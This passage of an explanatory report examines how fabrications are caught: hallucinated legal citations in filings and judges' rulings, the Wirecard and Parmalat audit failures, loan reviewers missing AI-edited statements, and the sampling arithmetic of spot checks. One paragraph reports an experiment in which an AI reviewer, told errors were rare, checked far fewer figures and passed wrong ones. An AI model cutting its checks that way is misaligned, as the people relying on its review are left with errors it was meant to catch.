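Judges and their law clerks, who help them with research and drafting, are supposed to know the law independently of what the parties tell them. In *Noland* the appeals judges found the fake quotations but complained that tracking down the sources took excessive time in an otherwise simple case. Other judges have put invented cases into their own rulings.

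Invented cases can enter a ruling through a proposed order, which a lawyer for one side drafts for the judge. This is common in many state courts, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), and it means the judge reviews an advocate's work rather than writing the decision. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) concerned a Georgia trial court's order refusing to reopen a divorce. The order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, relied partly on two nonexistent cases. Both came from an earlier filing in which Lynch had cited seven cases, none of which seem to exist. Looking up any of the seven could have alerted the trial judge.

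The wife pointed out the two fake cases on appeal. Lynch did not respond to the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, of which seven were to nonexistent cases and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. The appeals court cancelled the ruling, ordered a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It made no finding about who had put the fake cases into the order. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports that Georgia's appeals court dealt with another lawyer-drafted order containing hallucinated authority a year later and called the practice "regrettable".

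A judge can adopt a fabrication even after a lawyer has pointed it out. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a protective order for her son. The father's lawyer cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005), and the mother's lawyer promptly told the trial judge that no such case existed at that citation. The judge copied the passage into a ruling for the father almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. The ruling also repeated a misstatement of the law that the mother's lawyer had flagged. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge.

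Even without the warning, the citation should have looked odd to a California lawyer, because it placed a 2005 decision in the fifteenth volume of a series of law reports that began in 2016. The opponent had already completed three of the four steps in a catch by selecting, checking and recognising the fabrication, but the judge did not act on it.

In 2025 two federal judges issued rulings with errors that began in their own offices. On 30 June, Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, then wrote to the court listing numerous quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. He also listed three cases in which the opinion said the claims had survived a motion to dismiss, when the courts had dismissed them.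 Misreporting these outcomes made the precedents look more favourable to Neals's conclusion than they were.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order with similar errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the two rulings between them misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and referred to people who had no part in the case. Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants found the errors.

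The judges explained themselves in letters that reached Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against office policy, and blamed the opinion's release on "human error". Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges said their drafts normally go through several levels of review and that the court had published an early draft by mistake.

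If these accounts are right, the usual review never took place, so we can't tell from them how well it works. The judges also had an obvious interest in presenting the errors as accidents of procedure. Wingate now requires a second independent review and has staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Printing should expose invented cases, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, but it will expose false descriptions of real cases only if somebody reads the printouts. Neals adopted a written ban on AI in drafting and added more levels of review.

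Nobody knows how many other rulings contain such errors. The office that administers the federal courts told Grassley that it does not systematically track AI incidents nationally, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*. Litigants are also an uneven check on judges, since the winning side has little reason to look for errors in the ruling.

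### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

An invented case is the easiest legal fabrication to expose. A citation gives the volume and page of a published set of reports, so anyone can look there and see whether the case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million citations. Scientific citations are harder to check, because a failed search for an obscure paper may mean only that the database is incomplete. Checking that a case exists takes almost no legal knowledge, and software can do most of it.

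A fake quotation from a real case takes a little longer to detect, because the reviewer has to open the decision and search for the words. Mostafavi's brief quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but the word "frivolous" appears nowhere in that decision. Most of the fake quotations in *Noland* came with the names of real cases, so a reviewer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed them.

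A text search helps much less when a brief describes a case without quoting it. The brief also cited *Peake v. Underwood* for the claim that repeating a certain kind of motion without new facts is frivolous. A reviewer would have to read *Peake* to learn that it does not discuss such motions. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a misdescribed case can survive both a citation search and a quick skim, because it may well concern a related area of law. Lawyers also legitimately disagree about what a decision implies, so a false description can pass for aggressive advocacy.

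In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer's correction made the errors harder to find. The day after the defendants reported fake quotations, the lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. A text search would have exposed the fake quotations, but the remaining errors could be found only by someone who understood the cases. The defendants had read the cases, and they objected again.

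### What a count of caught fabrications can show

Charlotin began the database in April 2025 and had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May. Hicks reports that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries on 12 October and counted 1,492 from the United States, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) lawyers.

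Self-represented people make up a similar majority in a British collection. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of entries as involving them, 18% as involving lawyers and the rest as mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group produced and how closely anyone checked them.

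Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. It therefore leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, those in decisions Charlotin didn't find, and many that an opponent caught but no judge wrote about because the parties settled or quietly corrected the filing.

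The database can't give a detection rate because it doesn't show how many filings with invented material went unnoticed. Suppose the 587 American entries involving lawyers were all the such filings that anyone caught. The detection rate would be 59% if lawyers had filed 1,000 in total, but about 6% if they had filed 10,000.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of documented hallucinations with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, and arrives at one per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true figure is almost certainly higher. The calculation gives a minimum rate but doesn't show what share of hallucinations courts catch. To measure that, researchers would have to look up every citation in a random sample of filings, including unchallenged ones, as the auditors of scientific papers did.

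### Do sanctions deter?

Courts can punish a lawyer who files an invented case, whereas conferences and journals can do little more than reject or retract a paper. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. Penalties are usually much smaller. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. People who represent themselves don't risk losing a licence, because they have none.

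Penalties deter people who know they are taking a risk, but a lawyer who trusts the research tool, or assumes that a colleague has read the cases, may not see any risk. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* to teach lawyers about this risk, but called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

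Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. The increase shows that sanctions and publicity did not make checking universal. But more lawyers were using AI and more people were looking for its mistakes, so the count could have risen even if sanctions and publicity prevented some fake citations. Hicks cites a survey in which the share of law firms' summer trainees who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year.

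The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the apparent decline, so a fall would not show that sanctions work.

Some of the decline is probably due to delays in finding decisions. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, Charlotin added about 230 of those 944 cases, roughly a quarter, after 2025 ended. A similar delay could account for much of the difference between the first and third quarters of 2026.

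The type of error may also be changing. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often consists of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Better tools may stop inventing cases before they stop misdescribing real ones. The count of detected errors could then fall faster than the number of false claims that judges read, because opponents and clerks would have to read the cases to catch the remaining errors.

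## Why do auditors sign off on false accounts?

Auditors do many of the source checks that peer reviewers and judges skip. They can inspect a company's contracts and ledgers, visit its offices and write to its bank. Ernst & Young (EY), one of the world's four largest accounting firms, still approved the 2016, 2017 and 2018 accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that about $2 billion of the assets on its balance sheet probably did not exist, and filed for bankruptcy three days later.

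### What an audit promises

An audit offers reasonable assurance only about material misstatements, those large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), a study of EY's files for the German parliament's inquiry into Wirecard, explains that EY, like other German auditors, had to plan its work so that it could uncover fraud with a material effect on the accounts. But an audit is not a criminal investigation, and time and staff are limited, so auditors check only part of the records and concentrate on the areas they think are riskiest.

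Auditors are also allowed to treat a company's documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. A fraud investigator who starts from an allegation would not make this assumption. The rule works against crude forgeries because they raise doubt, but it fails when a fabrication is plausible enough to raise none.

Auditors probably could not manage without some such rule. Accounting Today's *Auditing in the age of AI fakes*, an opinion piece, points out that bank statements and invoices now arrive mostly as digital files, which AI tools can imitate almost perfectly. It argues that forensic tests on every file would make audits unworkable, and that auditors should use software to pick out the riskiest 2–5% of documents. That would help only if the software ranks good forgeries among the riskiest.

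### How often do audits find fraud?

External auditors are seldom the first to discover a fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people in 143 countries and territories committed against the organisations they worked for. External auditors audited the accounts of 83% of these organisations but were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds, half as many as were discovered by accident.

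| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| By accident | 4% |
| External audit | 2% |

More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers or anonymous sources. These people had often seen something that was not in the accounts. People who supervise AI systems may have no similar source of tips.

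The 2% figure overstates auditors' failings, because most of these frauds were not the kind that auditors promise to find. Theft or misuse of the organisation's assets featured in 90% of cases, with a median loss of $100,000, which would be immaterial in the accounts of a large company. Only 6% involved false financial statements, with a median misstatement of $1 million. The frauds that external auditors detected first had a median loss of more than $300,000, about three times the median for all cases.

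The 2% figure also doesn't measure how often audits detect fraud. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had recently finished investigating, and accepted a case only if the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered. It probably also leaves out many false figures that auditors made companies correct before publication, since these may never have led to a fraud investigation. Only 2% of the examiners who took part were external auditors, while 59% worked in-house. ACFE credited only whoever detected a fraud first, so an auditor who would have found it a month after a tip got no credit.

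Frauds that audits prevent are missing too. Suppose employees would commit 200 frauds if nobody audited their employers, and the prospect of an audit deters 100. If auditors are the first to detect two of the remaining 100 and other people detect the rest, a study like ACFE's would attribute 2% of detections to audits, although audits had prevented or detected 102 of the 200 frauds. If instead audits deter nobody, and 900 frauds stay hidden in addition to the 100 detected, the study would still report 2%, but auditors would have found two frauds in 1,000.

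Defrauded organisations that were audited lost less than those that weren't (a median of $100,000 against $150,000) and discovered the fraud sooner (after 12 months against 15). This may be partly because audits deter or limit fraud. But larger organisations were much more likely to have audits, and were also more likely to have every other control ACFE asked about, such as hotlines and surprise audits. We therefore can't separate the effect of the audits from that of the other controls in this comparison.

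### Which evidence counts as strong?

People who commit fraud often create false documents to hide it. In ACFE's cases, 39% of schemes involved creating false paper documents and 28% involved creating false electronic ones, and many perpetrators altered genuine records. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment. A document from the audited company is weak evidence because whoever falsified the accounts may also have created or altered it.

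Auditors rank evidence by its source and by how it reaches them. A reply that an independent third party sends directly to the auditor ranks above a document from the company. The reply loses much of its value if it passes through the company first, because someone there could have altered or forged it.

Rödl & Partner found an example in EY's audit of Wirecard's 2014 accounts. Wirecard had outsourced part of its business to partner companies, which processed card payments for customers Wirecard had recruited. EY sent its own forensic specialists to find out more about one important partner, PayEasy. Wirecard gave them a wrong address, PayEasy's website was down and they couldn't reach anyone by phone. Two members of Wirecard's management board then set out to get the information themselves, and the board passed emails from PayEasy to EY shortly before EY approved the accounts. Rödl & Partner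 classed these emails as weak internal company evidence, not third-party confirmation, but EY's file recorded no objections.

### How false confirmations got past Wirecard's auditors

Wirecard reported that a trustee held much of the money from its partner business in escrow accounts, as security for the partners in case customers defaulted. An auditor can check such a balance by asking the trustee to confirm it, which is sensible because a trustee normally has no reason to lie.

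For several years the trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, an accounting company in Singapore. In September 2025 a Singapore court convicted its director, R Shanmugaratnam, of falsifying accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). Between March 2016 and April 2018 he issued 13 letters falsely confirming that Citadelle held Wirecard funds in escrow, more than €1.1 billion in all. Prosecutors said Citadelle held no money for Wirecard at any of the relevant times, according to The Week's *Indian-origin Singaporean sentenced to 10 yrs in connection with Wirecard AG fraud* (2026).

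The court found that Shanmugaratnam meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors. The motive was to keep up a business relationship with two Wirecard executives and James O'Sullivan, a British client of Citadelle who had instigated five of the letters. The court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both said they would appeal.

Citadelle's letters looked like strong evidence because it was a separate company from Wirecard. But its director had a commercial reason to write what Wirecard's executives wanted, which made the letters less independent than they seemed. US auditing rules include a warning about this kind of collusion.

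A confirmation can also be worthless because the person who signs it hasn't checked anything. The Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024) describes seven more false letters from another Singapore company, Strategic. Shanmugaratnam prepared the letters after Wirecard's auditors asked for confirmation, and they gave balances of between about €30 million and €55 million. The director who signed them, Thilagaratnam, admitted making no effort to check these figures against Strategic's bank account. The lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* without reading the cases made much the same mistake.

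EY had at least one chance to notice that something was wrong. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that the first reply to a confirmation request from Citadelle, the trustee, did not match the €150 million that Wirecard claimed to have in escrow. Wirecard's head of accounting said that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would follow, because Citadelle always handled these matters in two departments. On the same day, Citadelle sent Wirecard an email confirming the full amount. This email contradicted Citadelle's reply from a few hours earlier, and if EY received it only through Wirecard, it counted as internal evidence under the German ranking.

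### Could EY have found out?

A trustee keeps money in a bank, so an auditor who doubts the trustee can ask the bank. Fortune (2020) reports that OCBC, a Singapore bank, later said neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account there. Wirecard later claimed to hold the money in accounts in the Philippines, and EY saw statements for them. The Philippine banks told EY that the statements were fake.

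EY has said that Wirecard's fraud was elaborate, involved people at several institutions around the world and might have escaped "even the most robust audit procedures". This is a reasonable defence of anyone who believed Citadelle's letters, but it doesn't adequately explain why nobody got an answer from the banks sooner. Alexander Geschonneck, who led a special audit of Wirecard for the rival firm KPMG, told German MPs that there were no bank documents at all for the accounts from 2016 to 2018. According to the NZ Herald, he added that what KPMG did to check them "was not rocket science".

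Germany's audit regulator, APAS, also found "grave" and "repeated" violations of professional duties by EY, according to PYMNTS. EY decided not to challenge the ruling in court but said this did not mean it agreed. Compliance Week reports that APAS fined the firm €500,000, penalised five of its auditors and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients for two years.

The courts have not settled every question about the documents. A Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated its assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive, told judges at a separate criminal trial in Munich that he had created false bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name. His account is testimony, not a court finding like the one about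 the 13 letters, and that finding is under threat of appeal.

The earlier collapse of Parmalat, an Italian food company, shows how quickly a bank can expose a false confirmation. The US securities regulator, the SEC, alleged that auditors had approved a Parmalat subsidiary's 2002 accounts on the basis of a forged letter stating that the subsidiary held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports that the auditor asked the bank about the account in December 2003, and that the bank replied the same day that it didn't exist. The forgery had gone undetected for months because the auditors had relied on the letter without hearing from the bank itself.

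### Warning signs in the Wirecard files

Rödl & Partner found that EY's auditors understood how important the partner companies were to Wirecard's business and had listed inflated revenue from them as a fraud risk. In terms of the four steps to a catch, the auditors selected the right item but failed later by accepting weak evidence about it.

The files also contained reasons to ask for better evidence. Wirecard kept increasing the security it provided to its partners, although the audit file recorded no case between 2011 and 2018 in which a partner had needed it. As a result, the partner business brought in little cash even as its reported sales grew. The partner business was also more profitable than Wirecard's own card processing, although Wirecard did less of the work. Signs like these should end the presumption that documents are genuine, and an experienced accountant could notice them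 without checking any document for forgery.

EY's auditors asked members of the management and supervisory boards, the internal auditors and the head of accounting directly about fraud, and all of them considered the risk low. Such interviews are unlikely to expose a fraud that senior managers are running. German standards require auditors to assume a risk that managers will override the company's own controls, but EY did not record this risk.

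Rödl & Partner acknowledges that these signs are easier to recognize in hindsight. It examined selected parts of the audits, relied on EY's written records, and did not judge the audits as a whole. Its list of warning signs therefore supports the view that EY should have looked further, but we can't tell from it how many competent auditors would have done so at the time.

### Can experienced reviewers spot an altered statement?

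Many financial decisions begin with someone reading an applicant's documents before anyone contacts the bank. In October 2026, Ren, Shen and colleagues tested how well experienced people spot altered documents at this stage (*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*). They hired three freelancers who had worked as loan processors or underwriters, the people who assess loan applications. Each received a set of bank statements, tax forms, pay slips and similar documents for one fictitious applicant. The reviewers did not know that every file was an altered version of a genuine document. They were asked to do an ordinary review and report any problems, including doubts about authenticity.

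The three reviewers made 132 judgements and found nothing wrong in 115 of them. They cited a real sign of alteration in only 14 (10.6%). The sign was always a mismatch between identifying details, such as an account number that differed from one part of a statement to another, and never something visual. Reviewers also complained that some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same flaws.

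| Mismatched details in the file | Judgements | Cited a real sign |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found by the researchers | 31 | 0 |

So the reviewers did best where they could find the contradiction without opening another file. The table can't show that this was the reason, because different types of document tended to contain different mismatches. But it fits the distinction between appearance and consistency. The reviewers detected nothing from how the documents looked but caught some contradictions by comparing details within them, though they still missed many.

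The 10.6% comes from three people, each with a different set of files, and all the originals belonged to one person, so it is not an estimate of how often lenders catch altered documents. A lender might also ask the bank for confirmation before approving a loan. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes a document, and nobody recorded how long they spent. Only the first author decided which of their concerns counted as real signs of alteration. Ren and colleagues include employees of Scam.ai, which develops tools for detecting document fraud, so they have a commercial interest in showing that human reviewers miss it.

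The study also included no genuine files for comparison, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. Three of the 15 judgements that a file was suspicious rested entirely on features of the genuine originals, including a large transfer and an empty account, so an honest applicant with the same finances might have aroused the same suspicion.

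## How much can a spot check find?

Auditors and other reviewers who can't check everything often check a sample and judge the rest by it. How well this works depends mainly on how common the false items are. A random sample of 100 will almost certainly include a false item if one in ten is false, but usually won't if only one in a thousand is.

### The chance of a catch in a random sample

Suppose a reviewer is responsible for 10,000 items, such as references or invoices, and 10 of them are fabrications. The base rate p is 0.1%, so an item drawn at random is sound with a chance of 1 − p. If the reviewer draws n items and the draws are independent, all of them are sound with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives:

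P(sample includes a fabrication) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a sample of 100 this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

The draws are not quite independent, because the reviewer won't inspect the same item twice. Each sound item drawn slightly raises the share of fabrications among those left. For N items with D fabrications, the exact formula is:

P(sample includes a fabrication) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no fabrication. The exact chance in the example is 9.6%. The correction matters more for large samples. A 95% chance of including a fabrication requires 2,995 items by the first formula and about 2,590 by the exact one.

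Let r be the chance that the reviewer then checks, recognises and acts on a fabrication in the sample. Fluent text and limited attention keep r below 100%. A value of 30% is close to the earlier illustration and to the BMJ's results with planted errors. At that value, the reviewer has a 0.3% chance (0.01 × 0.3) of catching any particular fabrication and about a 3% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰) of catching at least one of the ten.

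Vets face the same problem when they test some of the animals in a herd for a disease and the test misses some infections. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, a guide from the US agency for animal and plant health, gives an approximate formula for the sample they need. With c as the desired chance of a catch, it is:

n = [1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)] × [N − (rD − 1)/2] / r

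In the example, a 95% chance of catching a fabrication requires an n of about 2,590 if r is 100%, and about 8,630 if r is 30%.

| Items inspected | Chance of at least one catch, r = 100% | Chance of at least one catch, r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 26% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 26% |
| 2,590 | 95% | 55% |
| 8,630 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% |

Catching one fabrication still leaves most of them in place. On average, a reviewer who inspects 2,590 items and recognises every fabrication among them will find 2.6 of the ten, and one who inspects all 10,000 but recognises only 30% of the fabrications (r = 30%) will find three. The PCAOB calls this failure of recognition nonsampling risk, because an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement. According to its sampling standard, good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, but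 the trials with planted errors give reason to doubt that for reviewers in general.

If the reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of sound items, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm, but only a 3% chance of catching a real fabrication. In *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, Green deals with this by setting how many positive tests vets should tolerate before concluding that a herd is infected. A reviewer of references can usually do better by looking up each flagged item again.

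The size of the collection matters less than people often expect, as long as the share of false items stays the same. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations. But if the number of false items is fixed, the sample must grow with the collection. APHIS calculates that when ten animals are infected and a test catches 86% of infections, vets must test 59 animals out of 200, or 300 out of 1,000, to detect the infection.

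### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewer checks n items and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of false items is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors for samples larger than 30, because surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications as if none could happen.

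After 300 clean items, the reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the items are false. In a collection of 10,000, that still allows up to 100 fabrications. This limit assumes that the reviewer would have caught every fabrication in the sample. If r is 30%, the rule limits only 0.3p, the share of items that are false and that the reviewer would catch. The limit on p is then 3/(0.3 × 300), or about 3.3%, which allows about 330 fabrications.

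These limits are not estimates of the error rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using them in later decisions can backfire. It recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known beforehand. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, do this for AI-written texts. They calculate the chance that a text contains no false claims, given that a partial check found none:

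P(reliable | passed) = a / (a + (1 − a)q)

Here a is the chance that the text is reliable before the check, and q is the chance that an unreliable text passes. The same formula works for the 10,000 items. Suppose the reviewer thinks the collection is equally likely to contain no fabrications or ten. A clean sample of 100 should raise the chance that the collection has no fabrications from 50% to only 52.5%, or to 50.8% if r is 30%. The reviewer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the other 9,900 items include a fabrication.

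Length alone can also make a text more likely to pass. Bańka and Chudziak built texts from claims that other researchers had labelled as supported or not, and checked five claims in each. Among texts with two false claims, 22% passed if they had ten claims in total and 88% if they had eighty. Half of the texts at each length were reliable, so the overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, while the chance that a passing text was reliable fell from 82% to 53%. Someone who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved. To stay 80% sure that a passing text is reliable, a reviewer would have to check five claims out of ten but forty out of eighty. These figures assume a checker who never makes a mistake, so a pass from a real reviewer would usually mean less.

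Too much reassurance can also reduce later checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model and can't show how people would respond, but a person who believes errors are rare has the same reason to check less.

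Lijo also calculates how much evidence would justify not checking at all. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to put right if the reviewer misses it. Checking then saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and it takes 352 audits that find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. This assumes the audits catch every error. If they catch only 30%, the number rises to about 1,180.

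By the same arithmetic, if a system makes a tenth as many errors, confirming its error rate takes a sample about ten times as large. *The Verification Tax* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The effort needed to verify that match grows without limit as errors become rare.

### Better ways to choose the sample

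Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect very few errors and want to know whether there are any. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* lists three inputs: the confidence level, the population size and the lowest error rate that the auditor would find unacceptable. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor assumes the true rate is below that level. The required sample size depends heavily on the rate chosen. For 10,000 items and 95% confidence, an unacceptable rate of 0.1% requires a sample of about 2,590 items, while a rate of 1% requires only 294. If ten of the 10,000 items (0.1%) are fabricated, a sample of 294 has a 74% chance of including none of them.

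Some auditors use the same name for a much smaller test. Haney, writing about audits of payment claims, describes a "probe" or discovery sample of 30 claims. The analyst draws a full sample if overpayments exceed a threshold such as 5%; otherwise the audit may end. A sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of including at least one of the ten fabrications. If the claims were of equal size, one fabrication would make up 3.3% of the sample, which is below the threshold. This is a sensible way to find frequent overpayments, but a single invented claim should lead to further checks however small its share.

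An auditor can also give some items a higher chance of selection. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor picks individual euros from the total and examines the items that contain them, so an invoice for €10,000 is a hundred times as likely to come up as one for €100. A simple random sample of 100 out of 10,000 items has a 1% chance of including any particular item. If that item makes up 1% of the total value, picking 100 individual euros has a 63% chance of including it. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item so large that a misstatement in it could matter by itself, and to sample only the rest.

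Weighting by risk works in a similar way. Suppose the reviewer picks the 1,000 riskiest of the 10,000 items, and these include eight of the ten fabrications. Taking all 100 samples from that group raises the chance of including at least one fabrication from 9.6% to 57%. But plausible fabrications look ordinary, and if none of them are in the group, the chance falls to zero.

Checking some cases outside the risky group limits this loss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviewing US food benefit cases in two ways, using AI flags alone or AI flags plus ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions meeting the study's target fell from 21 to 17 with flags alone, but only from 27 to 25 with both.

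Finding one fabrication should change how a reviewer checks the rest. IAASA advises auditors to look for a feature that the errors share, such as a location, product or period, and suggests they may then check every item with that feature. It allows them to dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances and after further work. The PCAOB adds that fraud calls for a broader response than an honest error. Auditors also project what they find onto the whole population, but a projection from one fabrication is very rough. In the example, one fabrication in a sample of 100 would suggest 100 in the collection, ten times the true number.

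### Clusters, predictable samples and rare harms

False items often come in groups. In İlter's corrected audit of survey papers, 11 of the 13 invented references were in two of the fifty papers. Suppose the 10,000 items are in 200 documents of 50 each, and the reviewer reads two whole documents. The chance of picking at least one document with a fabrication is 9.8% if the ten fabrications are in ten different documents, but only 1% if they are all in the same one. A discovery sample of whole documents can therefore find no fabrications more often than the standard formula implies.

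Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a general measure of how much information clustering costs, called the design effect:

D_eff = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items taken from each group, and ρ measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 50 items per document and a ρ of 0.2, the value in one of Stevenson's examples, the design effect is 10.8. For estimating an error rate, the 100 items give only as much information as about nine independent ones.

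The remedy is to check one item from each of 100 documents and, if the reviewer finds a fabrication, read the whole document it came from. The sample then has a 10% chance of including a fabrication from the single bad document, and finding it leads the reviewer to the other nine fabrications. Clustering therefore makes escalation more useful if the first sample is spread widely. It helps risk weighting only if the reviewer can guess where the clusters are.

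An author who can predict which items a discovery sample will contain can keep fabrications out of it, however large it is. IAASA warns against habits such as always choosing, or always skipping, the first or last entry on a page. Weighting by value has a similar weakness. If employees know that the auditor examines every invoice above €10,000, they can forge several for €9,000. They can also defeat escalation by giving the forgeries different dates and suppliers, so that finding one doesn't lead the auditor to the others.

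Random selection is the usual defence, and it can work together with risk scores. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses an AI system's confidence scores to decide which of its decisions to audit. The method aims to limit the expected share of errors that escape, even if the pattern of errors changes in response to earlier audits. But it counts every error in an audited decision as caught. With an r of 30%, 70% of errors would escape even if the auditor reviewed every decision.

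Sampling is least useful when most of the harm comes from one item. To have a 95% chance of including a particular item, the reviewer must inspect 9,500 of the 10,000, and if r is 30%, the chance of catching it can't exceed 30% at any sample size. Escalation doesn't help because there is no earlier hit to trigger it. Weighting the sample toward important items can help, but only if the reviewer knows in advance which ones matter. This is fairly easy with accounts because each item has an amount next to it. A forged letter for €3.95 billion, like the one in Parmalat's accounts, should be in every auditor's sample. A long report doesn't list how much each claim matters, and the claim that a decision depends on may be in a footnote.

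### What spot checks do well

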